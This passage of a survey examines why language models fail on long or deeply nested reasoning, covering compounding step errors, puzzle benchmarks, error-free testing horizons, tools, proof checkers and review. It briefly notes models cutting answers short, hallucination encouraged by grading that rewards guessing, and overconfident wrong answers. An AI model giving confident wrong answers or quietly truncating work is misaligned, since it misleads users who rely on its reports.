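This experiment stopped at level two, where CenterBench also found high accuracy on easy questions and only a small effect of plausibility. It cannot show whether GPT-5 would remain accurate at level six, and CenterBench tested older, weaker models. The two results are compatible, but neither shows the depth at which current models begin to fail.

Reasoning had mixed effects in Amouyal and colleagues' experiment. It raised GPT-5's average accuracy over all seven structures from about 66% to 89%, with most of the gain on garden-path sentences. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on centre embedding from 25% to 86% but lowered accuracy on the other six structures.

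## Working in steps, and where errors return

Each time a model writes a token, it runs through all its layers again. If a model with 60 layers writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its answer can depend on about 60,000 layers of computation in sequence, instead of 60. Because the number of tokens can grow with the problem, written steps in principle remove the limit set by a fixed number of layers.

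### Evaluating a formula line by line

The formula `((1 and 0) or not 0) and not (1 and (0 or 1))`, where 1 means true and 0 means false, has four levels. A model with a fixed number of layers probably can't evaluate formulas that branch like this one in one pass once they are large enough. It can instead write one short line for each operator and name each result.

| Name | What the model writes | Earlier results it needs |
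|---|---|---|
| a | 1 and 0 = 0 | None |
| b | not 0 = 1 | None |
| c | a or b = 1 | a, b |
| d | 0 or 1 = 1 | None |
| e | 1 and d = 1 | d |
| f | not e = 0 | e |
| g | c and f = 0 | c, f |

The formula evaluates to false. To write each line, the model has to find the next operator, look up at most two values and combine them. It finds an operator's inputs by matching brackets, which a fixed number of layers can do at any depth. A formula with a thousand operators takes a thousand lines, whether it is ten levels deep or a thousand. The locate-and-replace method by He also solved formulas in steps, but it used an ordinary program to manage the rounds.

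The same approach works for any computation. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Given enough time and tape, it can run any program. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that a transformer can imitate such a machine by writing a number of tokens roughly proportional to the number of steps the machine takes. A token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves.

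Several earlier proofs assumed numerical precision that grows with the length of the computation. Brösamle and Eckstein's version works with the rounded numbers that real models use, but the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. All of these proofs concern what a model can compute in principle, so they don't guarantee that a trained model will carry out the steps correctly.

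### How small error rates multiply

Each written step can also introduce a mistake. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and with 99.9% after about 693. The table gives the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to each of three levels.

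| Accuracy per step | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step can therefore matter a great deal. A rise from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long possible, though it looks minor on a test of single steps. The table also shows that the number of steps a model can complete depends heavily on the required reliability. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 693 steps, but can complete only about ten if it may fail no more than once in a hundred runs.

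The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally reliable, and that a single error ruins the result. Real tasks can break each of these assumptions.

Errors often cluster in the same runs. Suppose a model gets every step right in half its runs, but gets every step wrong in the other half because it misinterprets its instructions. Its average accuracy per step is 50%, so the formula gives it almost no chance of completing 100 steps correctly, yet it does so half the time. Steps can also become less reliable as the text gets longer, which makes long runs fail more often than the formula predicts from short ones.

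Some errors have no effect on the answer. The result of `0 and (...)` is 0 whatever the model writes for the part in brackets. Other errors can be repaired if something detects them. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, and a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps and never rejects a right one. If the model redoes each rejected step until the check accepts it, about 99.9% of accepted steps are right, and half of the runs have failed by about step 687 instead of step 69. A model that checks its own work may gain less, because whatever caused the error can also affect the check.

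### Models misled by their own errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model does not need to plan or recall any facts. The prompt contains a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If `apple` is 12 and `chair` is −7, a model given `apple` and then `chair` should answer 12 and then 5.

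The models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, making a chosen share of them wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as right if the model had correctly added the new number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the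 earlier answers were all right, but they too did worse when some were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for the effect in which a model's errors make further errors more likely. They suggest it occurs because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Self-conditioning cannot explain why flawless runs become rare, because it begins only after the first error. It matters most in work that tolerates or repairs occasional mistakes.

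Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to previous answers. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would require an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. These are all 2025 models. A sum is a fairly forgiving test because a model can add the numbers in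 groups and in any order.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, a player moves the top seven aside, moves the largest, and moves the seven back on top of it. Moving seven disks requires moving six in the same way, and so on. Each disk therefore adds a level of nesting, and the shortest solution for N disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight.

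In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, this puzzle and three others of adjustable size. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places, and in Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. A program checked every move the models made.

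On small puzzles, models without reasoning matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the full solution method in the prompt did not help in the two puzzles where the researchers tried it, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

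Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the tests were at fault. The objections were:

- Large Tower of Hanoi puzzles need very long answers. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which is more than the limit of 64,000 that applied to most of the models.
- Models may choose to stop before they reach the limit. One wrote that it would stop so as not to make its answer too long.
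- River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the researchers had marked models as wrong for failing to do the impossible.

*The Illusion of Thinking* replies to these points in an added appendix, which excludes Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks, where listing the moves takes only one or two thousand tokens. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. Most models failed River Crossing at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

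The reply is convincing about these smaller puzzles. A model that deliberately stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves, not one that goes wrong at move 40. The researchers also ruled out random choice of tokens as the main cause. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with some randomness.

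Errors that compound over more moves explain part of the decline, but the decline is steeper than a constant error rate per move would produce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "almost perfect" means 95%, each move was right about 99.8% of the time, and at that rate about two-thirds of its eight-disk solutions should have been correct. But almost none of the eight-disk solutions it tried in its reasoning were correct. Either each move became less reliable in larger puzzles or the model changed its approach. Lawsen notes that in large puzzles, models often skipped the intermediate positions and went straight to a list of moves.

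Rarity probably matters too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, rather than list its 32,767 moves. They were very accurate, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, which fits Sinha and colleagues' view that they failed at carrying it out. It is weaker evidence that they could have worked out the method themselves, since the program is a standard exercise that was almost certainly in their training text.

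### Other tests of long reasoning

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of steps from 5 to 50 in three tasks. In the first, the model tracks a three-by-three grid while instructions rotate it or shift its rows. In the second, it tracks seven variables whose values change. In the third, ten people form alliances and rivalries, and each new relationship can imply others. The model must give the relationship between two of them at the end.

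For each model and task, the researchers chose the value of p that made pⁿ best fit the results. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy, with the formula's values in brackets.

| Task | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 58% (69%) | 25% (48%) | 20% (16%) | 10% (3%) |
| Variables | 98% (94%) | 90% (88%) | 80% (72%) | 55% (52%) |
| Relationships | 35% (48%) | 5% (23%) | 5% (3%) | 5% (0%) |

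The formula pⁿ fits the task with variables well. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell faster than the formula predicts at first and more slowly later. Chapra and colleagues treat pⁿ as an optimistic estimate because one error corrupts the steps that follow, but the grid results at 50 steps were better than the estimate. Lucky answers partly explain the better results. In the grid task, 21% of Claude's right answers came after a wrong intermediate step, as did 56% in the relationships task. Judging only by final answers would therefore overestimate how well the model followed the steps.

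Chapra and colleagues see the early failure on relationships as a sign of a limit in the models' design. A simpler explanation is that the steps are not comparable. Ten people form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change many of them, so a single step may involve dozens of smaller ones. At 15 steps, Claude got 0 out of 20 right whether or not it was told to restate all the relationships after every update. Giving each person a numbered slot raised its accuracy to 20%. Keeping track of position may therefore have been part of the difficulty, as it was when models tried to count identical letters. The benchmark did not test reasoning models.

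In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim tested eight reasoning models on problems in Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. If every clerk is an employee and every employee has a badge, concluding that a particular clerk has a badge takes two deductions. The hardest problems needed chains 22 deductions deep. All eight models fell to chance as the chains got deeper, most of them beyond a depth of ten. The hardest problems were also 62,000 tokens long, so their length may also be a cause.

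*LongCoT* has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. The questions are short, but solving them takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning, with many steps that depend on one another. Leading models can do each step on its own, but when the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Both models have since had successors, so these scores may be out of date.

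### Summaries and looped networks

If models are less reliable on long text, one remedy is to keep the text short. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes that a model regularly replace its reasoning so far with a summary and continue from there. A good summary leaves the model's predictions about what comes next unchanged.

Brösamle and Eckstein's proof also covers this method. With it, the amount of text the model must read at once depends on how much memory the Turing machine needs, not on how long it runs. They also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by a standard search, which fills in squares one by one and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Models that used summaries solved very hard Sudokus reliably. Models of the same size that kept all their reasoning failed once that reasoning passed a certain length.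 Making these models larger helped, but computing with more precise numbers made almost no difference.

A Sudoku is easy to summarize because the state of the search fits in a small space. In a legal argument or a large program, it may be unclear which details will matter later, and a model that works only from a summary cannot recover what it left out.

Looped networks take extra steps by applying the same layers repeatedly, without writing anything. The network in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* works this way, and it handled deeper formulas than those in its training. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined how two such designs work. In one task, the network starts from an entity and follows a list of relations. For example, "Ana, mother, employer, country" leads from Ana to her mother, then to her mother's employer, then to the employer's country. Training used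 lists of up to 11 relations and gave only the final answer for each.

One of the designs learned to keep the current entity at a fixed position and apply one relation per loop. With 14 relations, it still passed through the right entity at every step. When the researchers replaced the stored entity with one from another example, the network applied the next relation to the new entity, so it was using what it had stored. The network also kept a signal of which relations it had used. Changing this signal for the 14th relation reduced the accuracy of that step to 9.4%, and restoring it brought accuracy back to 93.8%.

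On much longer lists, both designs became unreliable. The stored entities or the signals of progress deteriorated, and the networks rarely corrected the resulting errors. Looping therefore provides more computation but doesn't stop errors from multiplying. Written steps have an advantage here because a written 7 is exactly a 7 when the model reads it back, whereas a looped network passes on vectors, in which small inaccuracies can build up. But if the model writes the wrong digit, it reads that digit back just as exactly.

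Liang and colleagues also found that looped networks can give correct answers on inputs longer than those in training without representing every intermediate result. Some tasks allow shortcuts, so such success does not prove that a network has learned the full procedure.

### Calculators and parsers

A model can also hand the steps to an ordinary program. A parser, for example, reads a formula and works out which parts are nested inside others, usually with a stack. The model only has to copy the formula into a request and read the result. If the program does a thousand additions in one call, the model has a few chances to make a mistake instead of a thousand.

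*The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) compared tool use with written reasoning alone in twelve models. On a test that requires keeping track of a changing state, accuracy was 76–94% with tools and 17–42% without. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps. Further training on the shortest possible solutions added less than three percentage points, and Yiu takes this as support for a limit in the models' design. But other kinds of training might still work, and GPT-5's sums of more than 2,000 numbers show that any such limit varies greatly with the task.

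Tools also have limits, but they usually report an error when they reach one. Python stops with an error message if a program has brackets nested more than 200 deep, whereas a language model may give a wrong answer that looks like any other. Most of the remaining risk is that the model sends the tool the wrong input. A calculator will correctly evaluate the formula it receives, but the answer will be wrong if the model has dropped a bracket or, when asked for "10% off, then £5 off", has subtracted the £5 first.

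Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. They also doubt that a model could coordinate many tools if it cannot carry out a long series of steps. A project with hundreds of tool calls does bring back the original problem. If each call is right 99% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, only about 13% of projects with 200 calls will be free of errors.

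### Proofs that a computer can check

A model can also write mathematical proofs for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. One example is Anthropic's computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Lance Fortnow discusses on the Computational Complexity blog.

A model can make mistakes along the way and still produce a proof that passes the checker. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, only about one attempt in 23,000 is free of errors, and nobody knows which one. With a checker that tests each step, the model has to redo about ten steps, and the finished proof has no errors. If the checker only accepted or rejected whole proofs, without showing where they fail, the model would need about 23,000 attempts on average.

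A checker also makes it easier to divide the work. Once it has accepted an intermediate result, other models can use it without reading the proof. Each model can work from a fairly short text that contains no undetected logical errors from earlier steps. This avoids the conditions that caused trouble in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

Finding a proof is still difficult, because a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof. Similarly, the program that checked moves in the Tower of Hanoi could reject an illegal move but not a legal one in the wrong direction.

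A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. In Lean, a widely used checker, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A theorem that uses subtraction may therefore mean something its author didn't intend, and Lean will still accept a proof of it. A one-line statement is easy to inspect, but the task gets harder when a statement depends on many definitions, and an error in any of them changes what the proof establishes.

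## What these failures mean for relying on learned systems

Most answers from learned systems do not come with a proof that a computer can check. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract or a reading of a chart usually relies on the system's record instead: it did well on the cases I saw, so it will do well on this one. The inference needs four premises:

1. The system really was right on the cases the person saw.
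2. The system that answers now is the same one, with the same settings.
3. The new case comes from the same mix of cases as the old ones.
4. Errors fall evenly across that mix, so the new case is no more likely than any other to go wrong.

Learned systems make errors more often on rare and deep inputs, so their average accuracy can be misleading for those inputs. Wei's first network got every typical string right and `((id))` wrong every time. Its average accuracy was a good forecast for the next thousand typical strings, but someone who had just typed `((id))` needed to know its accuracy on double brackets, which was zero.

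The mix of cases can also change. People who are happy with a system's work on simple contracts may start giving it complicated ones, which its record doesn't cover.

### What an error-free test shows

A system with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing 3,000 random tests without an error. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.1%, and lower when p is higher. Passing all 3,000 tests therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on the system's error rate, with 95% confidence. In general, n error-free tests give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

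The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose one contract in 10,000 has exceptions nested three deep, and the system misreads all of them. Its overall error rate from these contracts is 0.01%, well below the bound, and there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 3,000 contracts includes none of them. To get a 0.1% bound for these contracts alone, a tester would need to sample about 30 million contracts at random, or 3,000 if the tester can write contracts of this kind deliberately.

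If the firm then takes on a client for whom one contract in ten has such exceptions, the error rate rises from 0.01% to 10%, although the system has not changed. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the error rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests. With k = 10, an upper bound of 0.1% on the test error rate becomes a bound of 1% in use. In the contract example k is 1,000, so the bound becomes 100%, which is uninformative.

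### How much one success says about the next

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeat a success on the same task and on close variants of it. Its 544 easy prompts form 136 groups of four. The prompts in a group test the same ability with small changes, such as different names or a different order of clauses. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave every prompt to 18 models six times, without tools, and estimated how often a single answer is right and how often a model would answer all four prompts in a group correctly four times each.

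| Model | One answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong every time, and half from prompts it got right only on some tries.

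The errors did not cluster much within groups, though. Among the twelve best models, in 61–85% of the groups with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A user who tried three versions of a task and saw no mistakes could still see one on the fourth.

These failure rates are higher than they would be for easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Some failures were refusals to answer, and counting those as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

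### The zero-error horizon

Random tests estimate how often a system fails. Sato's method, which found GPT-5.2's error on a bracket string, instead searches for the smallest instance that a model gets wrong. The model's zero-error horizon on a task is the largest size up to which it solves every instance. A tester tries all instances of size 1, then all of size 2, and so on, stopping at the first error. Anyone can then check the instance that the model got wrong.

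For brackets, GPT-5.2's horizon is ten characters, a range that includes 2,046 strings. It failed on the eleven-character string `((((())))))`, which has five opening brackets and six closing ones. A solver could reject this string from its length alone, because balanced strings always have an even number of characters. GPT-5.2 also failed to compute the parity of `11000`, so its horizon for parity is at most four bits.

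OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists scores of 100% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Those scores are for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, so they may not be directly comparable with Sato's results. Still, someone who knew only the benchmark scores would hardly have expected an error on eleven brackets.

Models can rank differently by horizon than by average. In multiplication, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters made fewer errors than the one with 1.5 billion (2,032 against 2,360), but had a shorter horizon. Larger models in the family also made more orderly mistakes. Of the smallest model's wrong answers, 58% were off by a multiple of ten up to 100, compared with 90% of the largest model's. Such errors are typical of a carrying slip in long multiplication. Sato sees this as a shift from memorised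 answers to a procedure. If that is right, past success becomes better evidence as models grow, because the remaining errors are concentrated in problems with many carries and a tester can guess where to look.

Dai and Fan rejected the first error as a measure of how far a model can count. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first error, so that error was usually an isolated slip. Denser testing can also move the first error earlier but never later. These are good reasons not to treat the first error as the point where a model loses an ability, but isolated slips still matter to a user who needs every answer to be right.

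A horizon also guarantees less if a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gets each of the 2,046 short bracket strings right 99.9% of the time. It has about a 13% chance of getting them all right in one run, and could then fail on one of them in a later run.

The method is practical only for small inputs because each extra character doubles the number of bracket strings. At 30 characters there are more than a billion. Sato made the search up to about ten times faster, but that allows only three more characters.

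#### Prompts and tools

A horizon depends on both the model and the prompt. Sato's multiplication prompt told models to answer with only the integer, which left no room for written steps. Even with reasoning, the wording can matter. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-5.4's answers to the same problems in two equivalent wordings. At medium and high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect up to size 1,024. At size 2,048 and high effort, it was right 94% of the time with one wording and 65% with the other. A test with only the first wording would have missed most of this drop in accuracy.

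One could object that nobody needs a language model for Sato's examples. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives exact algorithms for both tasks. For parity, a program stores one bit and updates it as it reads each digit, and for brackets, it uses a stack. Both algorithms take time proportional to the length of the input.

The objection holds for bracket strings given on their own, but small exact tasks often come up inside larger ones, such as working out which condition an "unless" belongs to in a tax rule. A model must detect that such a step needs exact work before it can call a program. Otherwise, the user gets the model's unaided answer.

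#### Newer models

By November 2026, the best models rarely failed on short text tasks if they had time to reason. On Kelly and colleagues' mathematical and symbolic prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on the measure that requires all 16 answers to be right. But at low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell to 55.1%. A developer who lowers the effort to save money could therefore cause errors that did not appear in testing at high effort.

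Newer models can be worse at some tasks. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 could count 618 identical items in Dai and Fan's test, while Claude Opus 4.7 could count 158, Opus 4.8 133 and Opus 5 179. Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20–30%, far too little to explain the drop after Opus 4.6. The median across all models still rose, from 27 items for 2024 releases to 56 for 2026 releases. Because an upgrade can improve a system on average but make it worse at a task the user needs, users should repeat their tests after every change of model.

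### How complex real problems are

Failures on deep inputs matter less if such inputs almost never occur. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the complexity at which models fail with the complexity of real data. In its main task, a model is given a list of one-way links between numbered points and must find a path from one point to another.

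Lookahead measures a problem's difficulty as the number of rounds of search a solver needs to be sure of the first step. Suppose a solver has to get from point 5 to point 6. Point 5 links to points 3 and 4. Point 3 links to 6, but point 4 links only to 1. The solver has to look two links ahead to choose correctly, so the lookahead is 2. A long path without branches has a lookahead of only 1, since there is one way to go.

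On the hard part of NLGraph, an older benchmark, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 found 99% and 96% of the paths. But the average lookahead of those problems was at most about 1.8, so the scores were little evidence of how the models would do on longer searches. Rameshkumar and colleagues made new problems with lookaheads up to 800. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly and eventually reached zero or close to it. The reasoning models rarely ran out of tokens, but their accuracy dropped at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and earlier when there were more branches.

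Part of the difficulty was finding links in a long, shuffled list. Models also failed on long paths without branches, but were almost perfect when the list gave the links in the order of the path. In 15 of 20 cases where DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a link in the list. The results therefore do not separate the effect of search depth from the effect of prompt length.

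A second task expressed the links as sentences such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and the model only had to give the next step of a proof. Accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32.

The researchers then measured lookahead in large collections of real data, including links between Wikidata entries. In that collection and in a combined set of 24 others, about 99% of the problems formed by picking two points had a lookahead below 100, the level where the models began to fail. Mathematical proofs looked much harder. In a large collection of proofs, half had at least 16 lines and a quarter had at least 32, the same range in which the models collapsed on the second task.

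Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that most real examples are within the models' reach but a long tail is not. Their figures support this for the graphs, but for the proofs the tail would be half of the collection. However, the number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of the lookahead it requires, because a long proof may have an obvious next step at every point. The graph comparison also has a weakness, since people don't choose their questions by picking two points at random.

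The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and AI systems have since written very long computer-checked proofs, so the thresholds are out of date. The method is still useful. A company can measure how complex its own cases are, find the level at which its current model starts to fail, and count how many cases lie beyond it. If that is even 1% of cases, a service with a million requests a day would have 10,000 of them daily.

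### Evidence from applied settings

*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) tested models on questions about patients' electronic health records. Claude Sonnet answered 30.6% of questions correctly when they needed one step of reasoning and 17.6% when they needed four. Extended reasoning raised these scores slightly, to 34.2% and 19.6%, but hardly changed the decline. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 also got worse with each added step. The decline fits the laboratory results, but depth cannot be the main problem when a model misses more than two-thirds of the one-step questions. Some records may have lacked the information the model needed.

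In one service already in use, long inputs exposed a fault that ordinary inputs could not reveal. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered access to well-known models by name. Three of its GPT models and two of its Grok models should have been able to count between 94 and 226 identical items. All five lost count at 44 to 46, and their wrong answers matched those of one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed that the small model was running under all five names. On shorter rows, customers would have seen the same correct counts that the advertised models give. Anyone who had tested the real models before buying access from this reseller would have been relying on test results from a different system.

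### Testing by depth

The most direct response is to test and report each level of depth and length separately, because an average can hide high error rates on deeper problems. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests models on problems that require combining linked facts. A model without reasoning made errors on about 58% of problems that needed two links and 85% of those that needed three. Reasoning models kept their error rate below 1%, although it rose slowly with depth. If nine-tenths of the problems in a test set had a single link, and the model without reasoning got all of those right, it would still score above 90% overall.

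Separate tests catch failures that depend on a property the tester has thought of, but they can miss isolated errors and errors that depend on wording or on a property nobody has measured. They also require many examples, because bounding the error rate at 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free tests at every level. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, so the tests should go deeper than any input the system will receive in use.

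### Adding rare cases to training

Developers can also add the difficult cases to the training data. Doing so made Wei's network worse at long flat strings, so developers should then retest the common cases as well as the rare ones.

Training on new examples helps most when the developer can generate a whole range of them, as with brackets. Preparing a system for every unusual version of a familiar question is harder. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. For example, a model gave the textbook answer to a riddle with a changed condition. Training on that riddle may correct the answer to it, but countless other conditions could be changed.

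Examples used in training can no longer serve as a fair test, so Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 prompts.

### Detecting unusual inputs

A system could instead detect inputs it is likely to get wrong and pass them on. This is easy for formulas and program code, because a parser can measure the nesting depth before the model receives the input, and a developer can set the limit at the deepest level that passed the tests. Rare meanings in ordinary language, as in "the see fell vacant", are much harder to detect.

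False alarms are another problem. Suppose a system gets one input in 10,000 wrong, and a detector flags 90% of those inputs and 1% of all others. Out of a million inputs, the detector flags 90 of the 100 errors and about 10,000 inputs that the system got right. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and the people who handle the alarms may stop taking them seriously.

A model's confidence is weak evidence that its answer is right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that every model it tested was overconfident about proofs, though stronger models tended to be less so. Most wrong answers came without a warning in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, where Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The researchers did not check how often the models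 hedged when they were right, so even at the 39% rate, doubt may not be a useful sign of error.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination partly to how developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The paper proposes changing the scoring of existing benchmarks so that they no longer penalize uncertainty.

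### Handing exact work to ordinary programs

For arithmetic, bracket matching and similar tasks, an ordinary program removes the problem of depth almost entirely, provided the model sends it the right input. Yiu proposes a way to decide when a model should hand over its work. The chance that it completes d steps without an error is at most

exp(−εd − γd²/2L),

where ε is a basic error rate per step. The term with γ and L makes errors more likely as the reasoning gets longer. A developer chooses the success rate that the job requires and solves for d, the number of steps beyond which the model cannot reach it. In Yiu's tests, the threshold was 19 to 20 steps for open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 28 steps for those with about 70 billion.

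These thresholds don't apply to other models and tasks. If an ordinary program can do the task, a developer hardly needs a threshold, because the program also costs less to run on short inputs.

Programs cannot take over tasks that nobody can define exactly. A program can find the innermost exception in a contract if someone has marked where each exception begins and ends, but deciding what the parties meant by that exception still takes judgement.

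### Human review

People can be misled when they judge a model's abilities by what they find difficult themselves. They often judge other people this way, and it is reasonable to trust a colleague who can solve a hard equation to count to eleven, because people who can solve the equation can almost always count. A model that solves the equation may still miscount.

Kelly and colleagues gave 315 candidate prompts to four people each and compared their accuracy with the models'. People did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, with 76% right, and best on tasks with images, with 84%. The models got 98% of the mathematical tasks right and 83% of those with images. The two sets of prompts differed, and the researchers had written all of them to make models fail, so only the order of the categories can be compared. Across 19 narrower categories, models tended to do better where people did worse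 (the correlation was −0.64). Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always solved it. Counting objects in a picture was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

Agreement among people did not predict which prompts the models would get wrong either. Models were right 89% of the time on prompts that all four people had solved, and 93% on those that only three had solved. A reviewer who checks only answers to questions that look difficult will therefore miss many of the errors.

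Human reviewers should be most useful for images, where people are accurate and models make most of their mistakes. Reviewers are less reliable with deeply nested text, which people also misread. A reviewer may have to write out the structure to check it, which can take as long as doing the task without the model.

Using a second model as the reviewer is cheaper, but different models often fail on the same input. In one group of spatial tasks from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, while the other three prompts caused few errors. If two models are each wrong on 5% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one input in 400. If they fail on the same inputs, both are wrong on one in 20, and the second model adds no protection when it gives the same answer as the first.

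Reviewers can catch some errors more easily if they see the model's written steps. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, mostly from small models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model had worked out the correct result step by step and then written a different final answer.
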